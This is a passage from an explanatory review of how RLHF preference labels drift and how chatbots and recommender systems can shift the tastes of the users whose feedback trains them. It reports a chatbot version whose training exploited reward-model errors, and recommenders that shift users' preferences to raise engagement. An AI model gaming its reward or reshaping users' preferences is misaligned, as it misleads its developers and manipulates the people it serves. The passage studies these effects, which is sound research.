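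The timing also gives little support to a gradual change in taste. If raters' preferences had moved steadily away from September's, the September model should have done worse each month. On static labels it scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%, so almost all the loss came at once. Either memorisation or an abrupt change in the conversations would produce this pattern.

The conversations changed abruptly on 30 September, a week after the first batch in the table, when Meta released a version that could send pictures unprompted during a chat. Nie and colleagues trained the same chatbot once on prompts from recent conversations and once on prompts from older versions, then gave each result to a random group of users. Engagement depth, a measure of how much active users chat, was 10.6% higher with the recent prompts. This shows that recent prompts are valuable for training, but it doesn't test whether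 raters would still give the old pairs the same labels.

### Stable and changing instructions

Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility of the batches to their annotation guidelines, which they changed as little as possible. This is plausible, since a rater who follows the same guidelines in September and December is less likely to drift. However, they did not compare these batches with any labelled under different guidelines, so their data can't show how much the consistency contributed.

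The instructions also changed in part. Meta revised the specific questions for raters as it added features such as image generation and found new faults in the chatbot. Two questions stayed throughout: whether a reply refused a harmless request, and whether it repeated a stock phrase. Meta may also have kept the rule for choosing between two replies, but it does not say so in the report.

Nie and colleagues report that emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of Meta's chatbot, which made replies seem templated and inauthentic. To correct this, they changed the guidelines and the mix of training data for versions 13 to 15. They report that emoji use then returned to a more suitable level.

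Such a change causes label drift. For example, a reply full of emojis might beat a plain one in October and lose to it in January under the new rule. A reward model trained on both months would learn a mixture of the two rules unless someone removed, reweighted or relabelled the October data. Nie and colleagues do not describe relabelling earlier batches.

The published figures don't show how well the correction worked. In the report's appendix, 20.2% of replies from version 10 contained an emoji, compared with 15.9% for version 11 and 16.7% for version 12, so the sharp rise doesn't appear in these figures. The appendix has no emoji figures for later versions. Even a clear fall couldn't have been attributed to the guidelines alone, because Meta changed the training data at the same time.

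Emoji use is also an unreliable guide to what labels reward. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Unclear instructions can change labels too. Bai and colleagues report that in early versions of their harmlessness task, raters tried to provoke harmful answers but had to choose the least harmful one. Some found this confusing and made mistakes.

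### The failure of version 12

If people's preferences had moved away from the labels, a chatbot trained on those labels might score well on the reward model without satisfying its users. Version 12, released in November 2024, fits that pattern. On prompts from user conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But when Meta gave the new version to a random group of users for a week, their engagement depth was 2.9% lower than that of a group that kept the old one.

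Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that training exploited errors in the reward model. They point out that on prompts from Meta's internal testers, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Both win rates compare the same two chatbots at the same date, so changing tastes do not easily explain why the rates differ. Simulated rounds of RLHF can fail in a similar way even when the judge never changes.

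The test does not show why users chatted less, so outdated labels could have contributed. It also lasted only a week, which was too short to show whether months of use had changed what people wanted from a character.

After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. They say versions 13 to 15 stayed below this limit, but their appendix gives 68.1% for version 14 on user prompts. Version 14 was among the most successful, with an 8.8% rise in engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the characters. So a high score from the reward model is not enough to identify overfitting, let alone drift.

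### Different raters, different labels

The people who supply labels also change between rounds. Bai and colleagues say their group of raters was not fixed and probably improved in quality. At one stage, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, so a few departures could have noticeably changed the average label. Meta added annotators during the Llama 2 project. It also found that model performance could vary markedly with the annotation vendor, though this finding was about example answers that annotators wrote for an earlier stage of training. For the character chatbots, feedback came from data vendors, user researchers and content specialists, but Nie and colleagues do not say how this mix changed from batch to batch.

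Anthropic's data give a rough idea of how much rater turnover could matter. Its researchers agreed with its raters on only about 63% of comparisons, so about 37% of the labels would have been different if the researchers had taken over the labelling. That is slightly more than the share of reversals needed to explain the September model's result in October. But some of the disagreement doesn't reflect different tastes, because people often contradict themselves when they judge the same chatbot answers twice.

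Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator, not just a few careless ones, routinely scores similar items inconsistently. Random inconsistency alone would lower accuracy within a batch as well as between batches, so it cannot explain a difference between the two. Something about the labelling would also have to change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers one possible change, in which working conditions alter a rater's state and so distort many labels in the same direction. A batch that raters completed under pressure could then differ from the previous one even if the same people labelled both.

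Bai and colleagues also noticed a possible effect of rater experience. The gaps between their early models' ratings were smaller than in a previous experiment. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but suggest that the raters may have been different people or may have come to expect more, having mostly worked with better chatbots before the test. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the text generation changed along with the raters' experience and possibly the raters themselves.

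Meta's batches have the same problem, since the chatbot, the conversations and perhaps the raters changed between batches. To separate the effects of these changes, Meta would need both the original raters and December's raters to relabel September's pairs.

Some developers avoid collecting new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a chatbot, takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. It uses some prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic began collecting for its 2022 work, but doesn't train on the dataset's preference labels. Like an AI judge with frozen weights, such a reward model avoids label drift but can't reflect any change in what people want.

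## What did recommender systems show about learning from behaviour they had shaped?

Recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or posts that each user sees, follow much the same cycle as repeated RLHF. A service recommends items, records how people react and retrains on those reactions, so each version of the system influences the data used to train the next. Researchers have good statistical methods to correct for the system's choice of what to show, provided that those choices don't change people's tastes. They have no equally reliable way to correct for changes in taste that the system caused, and findings from field studies differ on how much it changes them.

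### Missing reactions and changing tastes

Exposure bias arises because people can react only to what a system has shown them. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two users who both like drama, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system happens to recommend drama to both, both rate it highly, so it recommends more drama and eventually treats them as having the same taste. This happens even though neither user has changed, because the system never collected the ratings that would tell them apart.

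In a degenerate feedback loop, showing an item also changes how much a person wants it. Months of watching drama might make a horror fan lose interest in horror. The log would look the same whether or not the fan had lost interest, with many high ratings for drama and none for horror.

Exposure bias can badly distort recommendations even when users' tastes don't change. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated users who picked from recommended items according to an underlying model of choice, and retrained the recommender on their picks. The recommendations became inaccurate, and an item's popularity varied widely between runs.

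### Weighting each reaction

Suppose a streaming service has 1,000 users, and 400 of them like nature documentaries. Each fan has a 90% chance of being recommended one, and each of the other users has a 10% chance. The service then asks those who saw it whether they like the genre. On average, 360 fans and 60 others answer, so about 86% say yes, more than twice the true share of 40%.

Inverse-propensity weighting divides each answer by its propensity, the probability that the service would collect it. The 360 fans count as 360 / 0.9 = 400 people and the 60 others as 60 / 0.1 = 600, which gives the correct 40%. In general, if y is a user's answer and p the propensity, the user contributes y/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The average contribution is p × y/p = y, the same as if everybody had answered. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) shows the same cancellation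 for the prediction errors that a recommender learns to minimise.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested this on a table of film ratings that they had filled in completely, so they could calculate the true error of any predictions. They then hid about 95% of the entries, mostly low ratings. Two sets of predictions had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Unweighted estimates from the visible ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed their order, while the weighted estimates matched the true values. For predictions based on real ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves, weighting cut the mean squared error on randomly chosen songs from 1.89 to 0.99.

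The correction becomes unreliable when propensities are small. If the service recommended documentaries to non-fans with a probability of 0.01, about six answers would have to represent 600 people. If the probability were zero, no weight could replace the missing answers. Krauth and colleagues point out that zero probabilities are common because many services never recommend an item to the same user twice. Their solution uses ratings from dates when the recommendation was possible, and requires each user's response to an item to be stationary.

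Weighting gives a misleading estimate of existing tastes when recommendations change them. Suppose that half of the 60 non-fans come to like the genre after watching. The weighted estimate is now (400 + 30 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 70%, but only 43% of users currently like documentaries, up from 40% before the service recommended any. The 70% correctly estimates how many would like the genre if the service had shown everybody a documentary, and it would come true if the service acted on the estimate by doing so.

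The 2020 survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* notes that research on selection bias usually assumes a stable distribution of ratings for each user and item. Krauth and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by adding the date to the model of a user's tastes. That would help with tastes that change on their own, but a taste that recommendations have changed depends on what the person has seen, and two people can have seen very different things by the same date.

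### When exposure changes interest

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model this kind of change directly. A user's interest in item a at time t is a number μ, and in their simulations the probability of a click is the logistic function of μ. After the user sees the item, interest changes by a fixed step δ:

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + δ after a click

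μ(t+1) = μ(t) − δ if the user doesn't click

With δ = 0.01, interest rises by an average of 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.008 per showing if the user clicks 90% of the time, and falls by an average of 0.002 if the user clicks 40% of the time. Interest therefore tends to move further from zero, whether it is positive or negative.

Jiang and colleagues measure the total change as the distance between a user's current and initial interests:

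D(t) = √( Σ (μ(t) − μ(0))² ), summed over all items

Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, D(t) eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later falls back. It is strongly degenerate if D(t) grows without limit and stays large. For an item shown indefinitely, weak degeneracy requires little more than that interest always has some chance of rising when it is at or above a certain threshold, and some chance of falling when it is at or below that threshold. Strong degeneracy also requires that the change in interest at each step has a maximum size, and that on average very high interest rises, and very low interest falls, by at least some fixed amount per step.

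A positive δ meets all these conditions. Jiang and colleagues apply the strong result to every item in their simulation, but they drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, a range that includes negative values. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as when a listener tires of a song, and interest keeps returning towards zero. This still counts as weakly degenerate, because over unlimited time chance will eventually move interest past any limit, so weak degeneracy alone is little cause for concern.

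Other plausible reactions to exposure don't cause runaway feedback either. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe a bored viewer whose attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the recommended video. If every video has a quality of 1, the attention span settles at 2 from any starting point. The recommender shapes this viewer without degeneracy, so a loop's outcome depends on how people respond to seeing more of something.

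### Accuracy, exploration and new items

If interest grows with exposure, a more accurate recommender can make it grow faster. Jiang and colleagues compared several systems that each showed five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. The oracle system knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the five items that interested them most. The user was most likely to click these items, and the clicks raised interest further, so the same items stayed at the top. Interests changed faster under the oracle than under two standard learning methods that sometimes show unfamiliar items, and slowest under random recommendations. Only a system that ranked items by δ changed interests faster than the oracle.

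Random exploration slows the process because it spreads showings over the whole pool. In this simulation, a random recommender shows each item only one time in twenty. Exploration doesn't stop the process, since every item continues to be shown indefinitely. A little randomness even strengthened the oracle's effect, because chance showings uncovered items with a larger δ. Larger amounts slowed the process, as expected.

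New items can stop degeneration altogether if they let the system retire each item after a limited number of showings. The pool must grow at least in proportion to time, or the system will have to show some item an unlimited number of times. The system must also recommend the new items for them to help. In simulations of 10,000 steps, the oracle kept recommending the same few items even when five new ones arrived at every step, while degeneration levelled off under random recommendations even when the pool grew more slowly.

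These results all come from theory and simulation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes a user's interest directly, and they treat items and users as independent of one another.

### Removing the recommender's influence from ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover people's original tastes from a single undated table of ratings. They treated the observed ratings as the sum of true ratings and ratings that recommendations produced. Any rating could belong to either part, so they made strong assumptions: recommendations follow the similarity between items, users accept them with a constant probability α, and each further round of the loop matters less.

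Under these assumptions, the loop amplifies patterns that were already strong, such as a tendency for fans of one action film to like the others. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the table into such patterns and gives each one a strength s. Its strength before the loop was

−1/(2αs) + √( 1/(4α²s²) + 1/α )

With α = 1, which Sinha and colleagues used for real data, an observed strength of 2 shrinks to 0.78, while a strength of 0.2 shrinks only to 0.19.

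They then estimated the share of ratings that a recommender had affected. The estimate was 4–5% for two collections of joke ratings gathered without a recommender, 27% for Netflix and 28–38% for three collections from the film site MovieLens. In a music experiment, it was 11% when listeners couldn't see how often others had downloaded each song and 15% when they could. The estimates are in the right order where the answer is known. However, they were higher for beer and wine ratings than for fine food ratings, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that drinkers respond to common features, such as a wine's age. If so, the method can count shared taste as a recommender's influence.

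The method also keeps the true ratings fixed throughout the loop. If a recommendation turned someone into a lasting horror fan, the model could represent the new taste only as a true rating that had always been there or as contamination to remove. Sinha and colleagues call the true ratings "a convenient fiction".

### Predicting how a recommender would change people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences if a company released it. They train a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose. The network predicts a user's next preferences from their history, and an assumed choice rule turns those preferences into a predicted choice. To test a new recommender, they simulate a choice from the list it would show, add that choice to the history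 and repeat.

Carroll and colleagues compare the result with how preferences would develop under random recommendations, which approximate having no recommender. This baseline resembles the "natural evolution" in Carroll's later work on changing reward functions, except that random recommendations may also influence people.

In their main test, simulated users interacted with three recommenders. The first maximised immediate engagement, the second maximised engagement over a longer horizon, and the third was a long-horizon version with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table gives the value of users' choices, measured by three sets of preferences.

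| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current preferences would choose the long-horizon recommender, even though the choices of that recommender's users had negative value by both other standards. The penalty reduced the recommender's engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both baselines.

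These figures use the simulated users' real preferences, which a company wouldn't know. When Carroll and colleagues estimated those preferences from the logs instead, the long-horizon system's figures rose from −0.08 and −1.09 to +1.28 and +2.05. The estimates still ranked the penalised version higher overall, but they didn't show that the unpenalised version had made its users' choices worthless by their original standards.

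The study used simulated users who followed a theory from economics, and it contains no human data. The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would gain from shifting preferences. They say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

### What happened to real users

Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens in which the range of items users engaged with narrowed over time. Exposure bias alone could have caused the narrowing, so this early observational evidence could not show whether users' preferences had changed.

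Audits use automated accounts to test what a platform recommends. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes a co-author of one audit as saying that people who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. According to The Brighter Side's *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*, the automated accounts watched less partisan content than the real users they were matched with, and the sidebar moved to moderate videos after about 30 had played. This is evidence against the idea that the algorithm traps people in extreme content. But automated accounts have no tastes to change, and the audit can't show whether years of recommendations had helped form the real users' tastes.

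Experiments with people can test for such changes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. Making some recommendations more partisan changed what people watched but had little effect on their political attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow change.

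A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and more conservative in their opinions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, but their party identification didn't detectably change.

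Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. According to the University of St.Gallen, users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm, so it still had some influence on what they saw. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. If an algorithm has already changed people's views or the accounts they follow, removing it for a few weeks may not reverse those changes.

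The X experiment is good evidence that a recommender can cause lasting changes, but the changes were modest and concerned opinions on current issues, not tastes in content. A comparison after seven weeks also can't show whether the effect would keep growing, as strong degeneracy requires, or level off like the bored viewer's attention. The field evidence therefore gives little support for runaway loops, but it doesn't rule out smaller or slower influence.

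### From recommendations to answers

Exposure bias carries over to assistants. Raters can compare only the answers that a chatbot writes, so once training has made short answers rare, few new labels will show whether people have come to prefer them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) warns that tests on logged data favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which new models trained on such logs also resembled the old one. A chatbot developer who tests a new model on last year's comparisons could likewise favour models that write like last year's model.

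Inverse-propensity weighting is harder to apply to a language model's whole answers. A developer can calculate the exact probability that the model writes a given answer, but if the answer has 200 words, each with a probability of one half, that probability is less than one in 10⁶⁰. The weights would be unusable unless the developer grouped answers into broad types, such as long and short.

Such types are also the closest thing an assistant has to a catalogue. Jiang and colleagues' items can be whole categories, so an assistant that rarely repeats an answer word for word may still not provide the endless supply of new items that prevents degeneration. A user may see thousands of different answers that are all long, confident and full of bullet points.

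Chatbots share only some of a recommender's ability to target individuals. A recommender can lead one user towards horror and another towards romance, whereas a chatbot trained on pooled labels has one policy for everybody. Any influence from that training would tend to push users in the same direction, although an assistant that remembers past conversations can also adapt to each person.

People often click without much thought, and a click doesn't show what they would have chosen from a different list. Raters, by contrast, usually compare two answers under written instructions, which may limit how much a growing personal taste for long answers affects their labels. That protection is weaker when a company trains on thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users, or asks raters which reply is more engaging, as Meta did for its character chatbots.

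## What happens when an assistant learns from users whom earlier versions influenced?

When a company trains its chatbot on ratings from ordinary users, some of those users will have formed their tastes while using an earlier version. Each new version can then move further from what people originally wanted, even if it closely fits the latest ratings. How far it moves depends mainly on how strongly people adapt to the chatbot and whether their old tastes return.

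### One turn of the loop

In the running example, one turn of the feedback loop has four steps:

1. Version one writes slightly longer answers than users would have chosen, and months of reading them lead users to expect more detail.
2. Users judge new answers by these expectations.
3. The company fits a reward model to the ratings, treating them as independent evidence of what users want.
4. Training exaggerates the preference for length, so version two writes longer answers still, and users begin adapting to those.

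The mistake occurs in the third step, because the standard likelihood does not include any effect of earlier versions on how people judge. The company therefore counts ratings that partly reflect version one's style as new evidence in favor of that style.

This feedback loop can arise without anyone intending it. Training can also reward a chatbot for influencing people, but the loop doesn't require such a reward, because each training run only has to fit the latest ratings.

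### A model with two numbers

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. Place answer length on a scale where 0 is what users would prefer if they had never used the chatbot, and 1 is much longer. Let m be the style of the current version and u the users' taste after they have used it. The model has two assumptions:

- The chatbot pulls taste a fraction a of the way from its origin towards the chatbot's style, so u = a × m. Without the chatbot, taste would return to 0.
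- Training overshoots taste by a fixed amount b, so the next version has style u + b.

Each version's style is therefore a times the previous one's, plus b. The process settles when the style stops changing:

m = a × m + b, which gives m = b / (1 − a)

If training overshoots by b = 0.1 and a is 0.5, the chatbot settles 0.2 away from the original taste. If a is 0.9, the same overshoot makes it settle 1.0 away, five times as far.

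Now suppose taste has no tendency to return. Each version moves it a fraction a of the way from its current position towards the chatbot's style. The chatbot is always b ahead, so taste moves by a × b every round and keeps drifting without limit. The table shows the chatbot's style in each case when b is 0.1.

| Version | a = 0.5, taste returns | a = 0.9, taste returns | a = 0.5, taste does not return |
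|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 1.00 | No limit |

After ten versions, the process that will never stop moving has moved less than the one that will settle at 1.0, so a company could not tell from a few rounds which process it was in.

The overshoot b causes the movement. Policy training can produce this overshoot by turning a moderate preference into a near-certain choice. If b were zero and taste tended to return, any oddity in version one would gradually disappear. If taste did not return, the oddity would have a permanent effect. For example, with a = 0.5, a first version at 1 would move taste to 0.5, and every later version would be at 0.5.

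The usual tests would not reveal the movement, because every version in the table is exactly 0.1 from the taste it was trained on. Suppose that 90% of the time, users choose an answer that matches their taste over one that is a full unit away. A reward model that learns the latest taste correctly will predict 90% of these choices correctly in every round.

When a is 0.9 and taste has settled at 0.9, current users choose an answer at 0.9 over a shorter one at −0.1 nine times in ten. If people's dislike of an answer grows with the square of its distance from their taste, someone with the original taste would choose the shorter answer about 85% of the time. The same reward model would therefore correctly predict only about 15% of that person's choices.

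### A stable point need not be a good one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is measured on the data it produces.

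They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the part that X would predict anyway and ε is the strength of the prediction's own effect. Under squared error, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε). This is the same formula as in the chatbot illustration, with μ in place of b and ε in place of a. The optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, the stable θ is 0.14 and the optimal θ is 0.25. The optimum is more extreme because a bolder prediction makes the outcome more one-sided, and therefore easier to predict.

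The optimal chatbot in this sense could be one that makes its users easy to please. Neither definition refers to what people wanted beforehand. When a is 0.9, the chatbot that settles at 1.0 is stable, although people with the original taste would find its answers far too long.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the error function is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to the model. In the illustration with squared error, this means that a must be below 1. They also show that, under similar conditions, the distance between stable and optimal points is at most proportional to the strength of the model's influence. When the influence is strong, stable points can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

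These results require the same model to produce the same data whenever a company deploys it. That holds if taste returns to its origin, because taste then depends only on the current version. If taste does not return, people who have used twenty versions will judge the same chatbot differently from people who have used one, so the guarantee of convergence does not cover unlimited drift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in practice, a developer can retrain on the shifted data but will soon face the same problem again.

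### Holding on to some original data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller version of the loop. In each round, a model generates several outputs, and simulated users choose one using a rule that reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two options. The model then trains on the chosen outputs, while the users' preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the model's new output.

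If the model trains only on chosen outputs, it can end up producing a single output that its users prefer to all others. The starting point determines which output that is. Adding enough fixed reference data to every round leads to the same end state from any starting point.

The two-number model behaves similarly. Suppose that a share w of the training weight comes from labels that reflect the original taste. The chatbot then settles at

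b / (1 − a(1 − w))

When a is 0.9, giving the original labels half the weight reduces the final distance from 1.0 to 0.18. If taste does not return toward its starting point, the same mixture stops the drift at b/w, or 0.2. Pooling old labels with new ones can therefore limit a feedback loop, but it also leaves the reward model out of date when people have changed for good reasons.

Wei and colleagues' proofs apply only under strict conditions. If the outputs have unrelated features, their result on lock-in holds only if one output makes up more than seven eighths of what the model produces at the start. Their result on reference data depends on how sharply users distinguish between options. With the sharpness set to 1, it holds only if no more than about 0.3% of the training data comes from users' choices. With the value of 5 used in the experiments, the limit is less than one part in ten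 billion. Wei and colleagues call these bounds worst cases, and their image generator stayed balanced when 10% of its training data came from simulated choices.

The experiment without reference data is weaker evidence about changing tastes than it may seem. When the simulated users began by liking only pictures of aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they began by liking only cats, cats came to dominate instead. But the users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most 18% over the whole experiment, so a fixed taste for aeroplanes would probably have produced much the same result.

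### Do people adapt to a model?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, looked for adaptation among users of Midjourney, which generates images from written prompts. The model did not change during each interaction, so only the users could adapt. They collected prompts from a public channel over about five weeks and grouped them into 107,051 threads, each containing one user's attempts at a single image.

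In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts became longer and more complex over time. They also contained more repeated words and more "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little to the description of a scene. Later prompts were also more predictable when scored with GPT-2.

Users also tended to be happier with images from prompts of this kind. They requested a larger version of an image, which usually means they liked it, for 25% of prompts. Those prompts averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the rest, and had a higher proportion of magic words.

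Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest two explanations and find some evidence for both. Users may notice that they left out details, which would explain the longer prompts. They may also learn the style of language Midjourney handles best, which would explain the magic words. The study does not measure how much each contributes. Some users may also have learnt magic words from advice shared online rather than from the model's responses.

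Neither explanation requires a change in taste. Someone can want the same picture throughout and get better at asking for it. Each thread is also a short attempt at one image, so the threads do not show whether people's habits changed permanently.

Threads whose prompts grew longer had started with short prompts, while threads whose prompts grew shorter had started with long ones, and both groups moved towards a similar length. This finding is weaker than it looks because random variation would produce some of this pattern. An unusually short prompt, for example, is likely to be followed by a longer one.

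Even so, the study shows how adaptation could enter training data. A developer might treat the images that users enlarged as preferred and train on them and their prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that this could make the next model favour language that people adopted to suit the last one, though they did not train a model to test it.

Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' later opinions on the topic they were writing about. Kanwal and Tran consider it plausible that media more slowly change what people habitually pay attention to, and so what they come to seek.

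There is less evidence that people judge a new version of an assistant by tastes they picked up from an old one. Anthropic's researchers suspected that something similar was happening with their raters but could not confirm it.

### Counting the same opinion twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models what happens when users and a chatbot learn from each other but treat what they hear as independent evidence. In the model, N − 1 users and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number μ. Each user has a private estimate, which is the average of her own noisy measurements, and an aggregate belief, which combines that estimate with what the chatbot tells her. The chatbot learns the users' aggregate beliefs, combines them and reports the result to everyone. A user therefore hears her own opinion again as if it came from somebody else, and becomes more confident without learning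 anything new.

Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. Each trip from the users to the chatbot and back multiplies the group's existing confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 100 users, the product is 1 when both weights are 0.1 and 1.21 when both are 0.11. New measurements eventually correct early errors if the product is below 1, but above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs new measurements, so the errors become permanent. In simulations of the equations, beliefs converged to μ when the product was 0.9 and to a wrong value in every run when it was 1.1.

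The theorem behind this threshold appears to be misstated. In the printed version, users' private estimates fail to converge to μ when the product exceeds 1. That cannot be right, because a private estimate is an average of independent measurements and converges to μ whatever the chatbot does. The proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate belief, for which the conclusion makes sense. Even when the product exceeds 1, a user could still reach the truth by ignoring the chatbot and relying on her own measurements.

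Under the theorem, the group has no chance of settling exactly on μ, but the final error could still be small. A chatbot with millions of users also doesn't automatically exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger.

Preferences may have no true value corresponding to μ, but a company can still count the same evidence about them twice. If users like long answers partly because earlier versions of the chatbot wrote them, a million ratings in favour of length contain less independent evidence than the company assumes.

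Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on one of four controversial topics and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy with access to the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

The instructions may have caused part of this convergence. They described the authority as having expertise and the agents as keen to update their beliefs. They also forbade the agents to call the issue complex and required an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words, which makes moderate opinions harder to express. The simulation involved no retraining, since the authority received the opinions in its prompt.

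Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If new versions reinforced existing views, diversity should have turned downwards when one version replaced another. Their main measure of diversity turned downwards at all three replacements they could examine.

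The other results are mixed. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also compared messages from each of the most active 1% of users before and after updates. All six versions of this analysis suggested a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

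A new version can also change what people write about without having learnt from their earlier conversations, for example by being better at some tasks or refusing more requests. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity fell. They also analysed the topics of messages, whereas the feedback loop depends on how people rate answers.

### Changed users or different users?

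A chatbot's ratings can shift toward its style even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, half of whom choose long answers 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. Long answers win 50% of comparisons. The company then releases a version that writes longer answers, and 400 of the users who prefer short answers leave for a competitor. Among the remaining 600 users, long answers win 77% of comparisons. A reward model trained on their ratings will favour length more strongly, which may drive away more of the users who prefer short answers.

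*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies this process in politics. It draws on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

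Törnberg and colleagues tested how such sorting might affect training by fine-tuning pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One model in each pair received feedback from simulated users who were 90% Democrats, and the other from simulated users who were 90% Republicans. The researchers then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differed strongly.

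| Model | Questions on which the pair gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance in training, since this experiment included no pairs trained on feedback with the same political mix. But in all five runs for each model, the answers differed on average in the expected political direction, which chance would not easily explain. In a separate test with a smaller model, giving both copies feedback from the general population reduced disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

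They then simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose between four models according to political fit, while each model adapted to its own audience. When users cared enough about fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback, small initial differences grew. Randomly reassigning the feedback between models largely removed the effect. The rules they describe never change users' politics, so the models can move apart solely because of who uses them.

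A company that looks only at its average ratings could easily mistake a change in who its users are for a change in users' preferences. Performative prediction does not distinguish the two because, as Dean and colleagues point out, it describes how a model affects a population, not each individual. The same distribution D(θ) could represent people who changed their minds or a different set of people.

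Input shift can have the same effect, for example if people bring harder questions to a chatbot once it has improved. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo for different tasks, but doubt that this fully explains the contrasting trends on moral and political subjects.

A user may also rate long answers more highly because she has learnt to specify what she needs, as some Midjourney users may have done, and so receives better ones. The chatbot has influenced her behaviour, but her underlying preferences may be the same. A company could reasonably learn from her ratings, but it should not assume that new users would rate the same answers as highly.

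### Testing the whole loop

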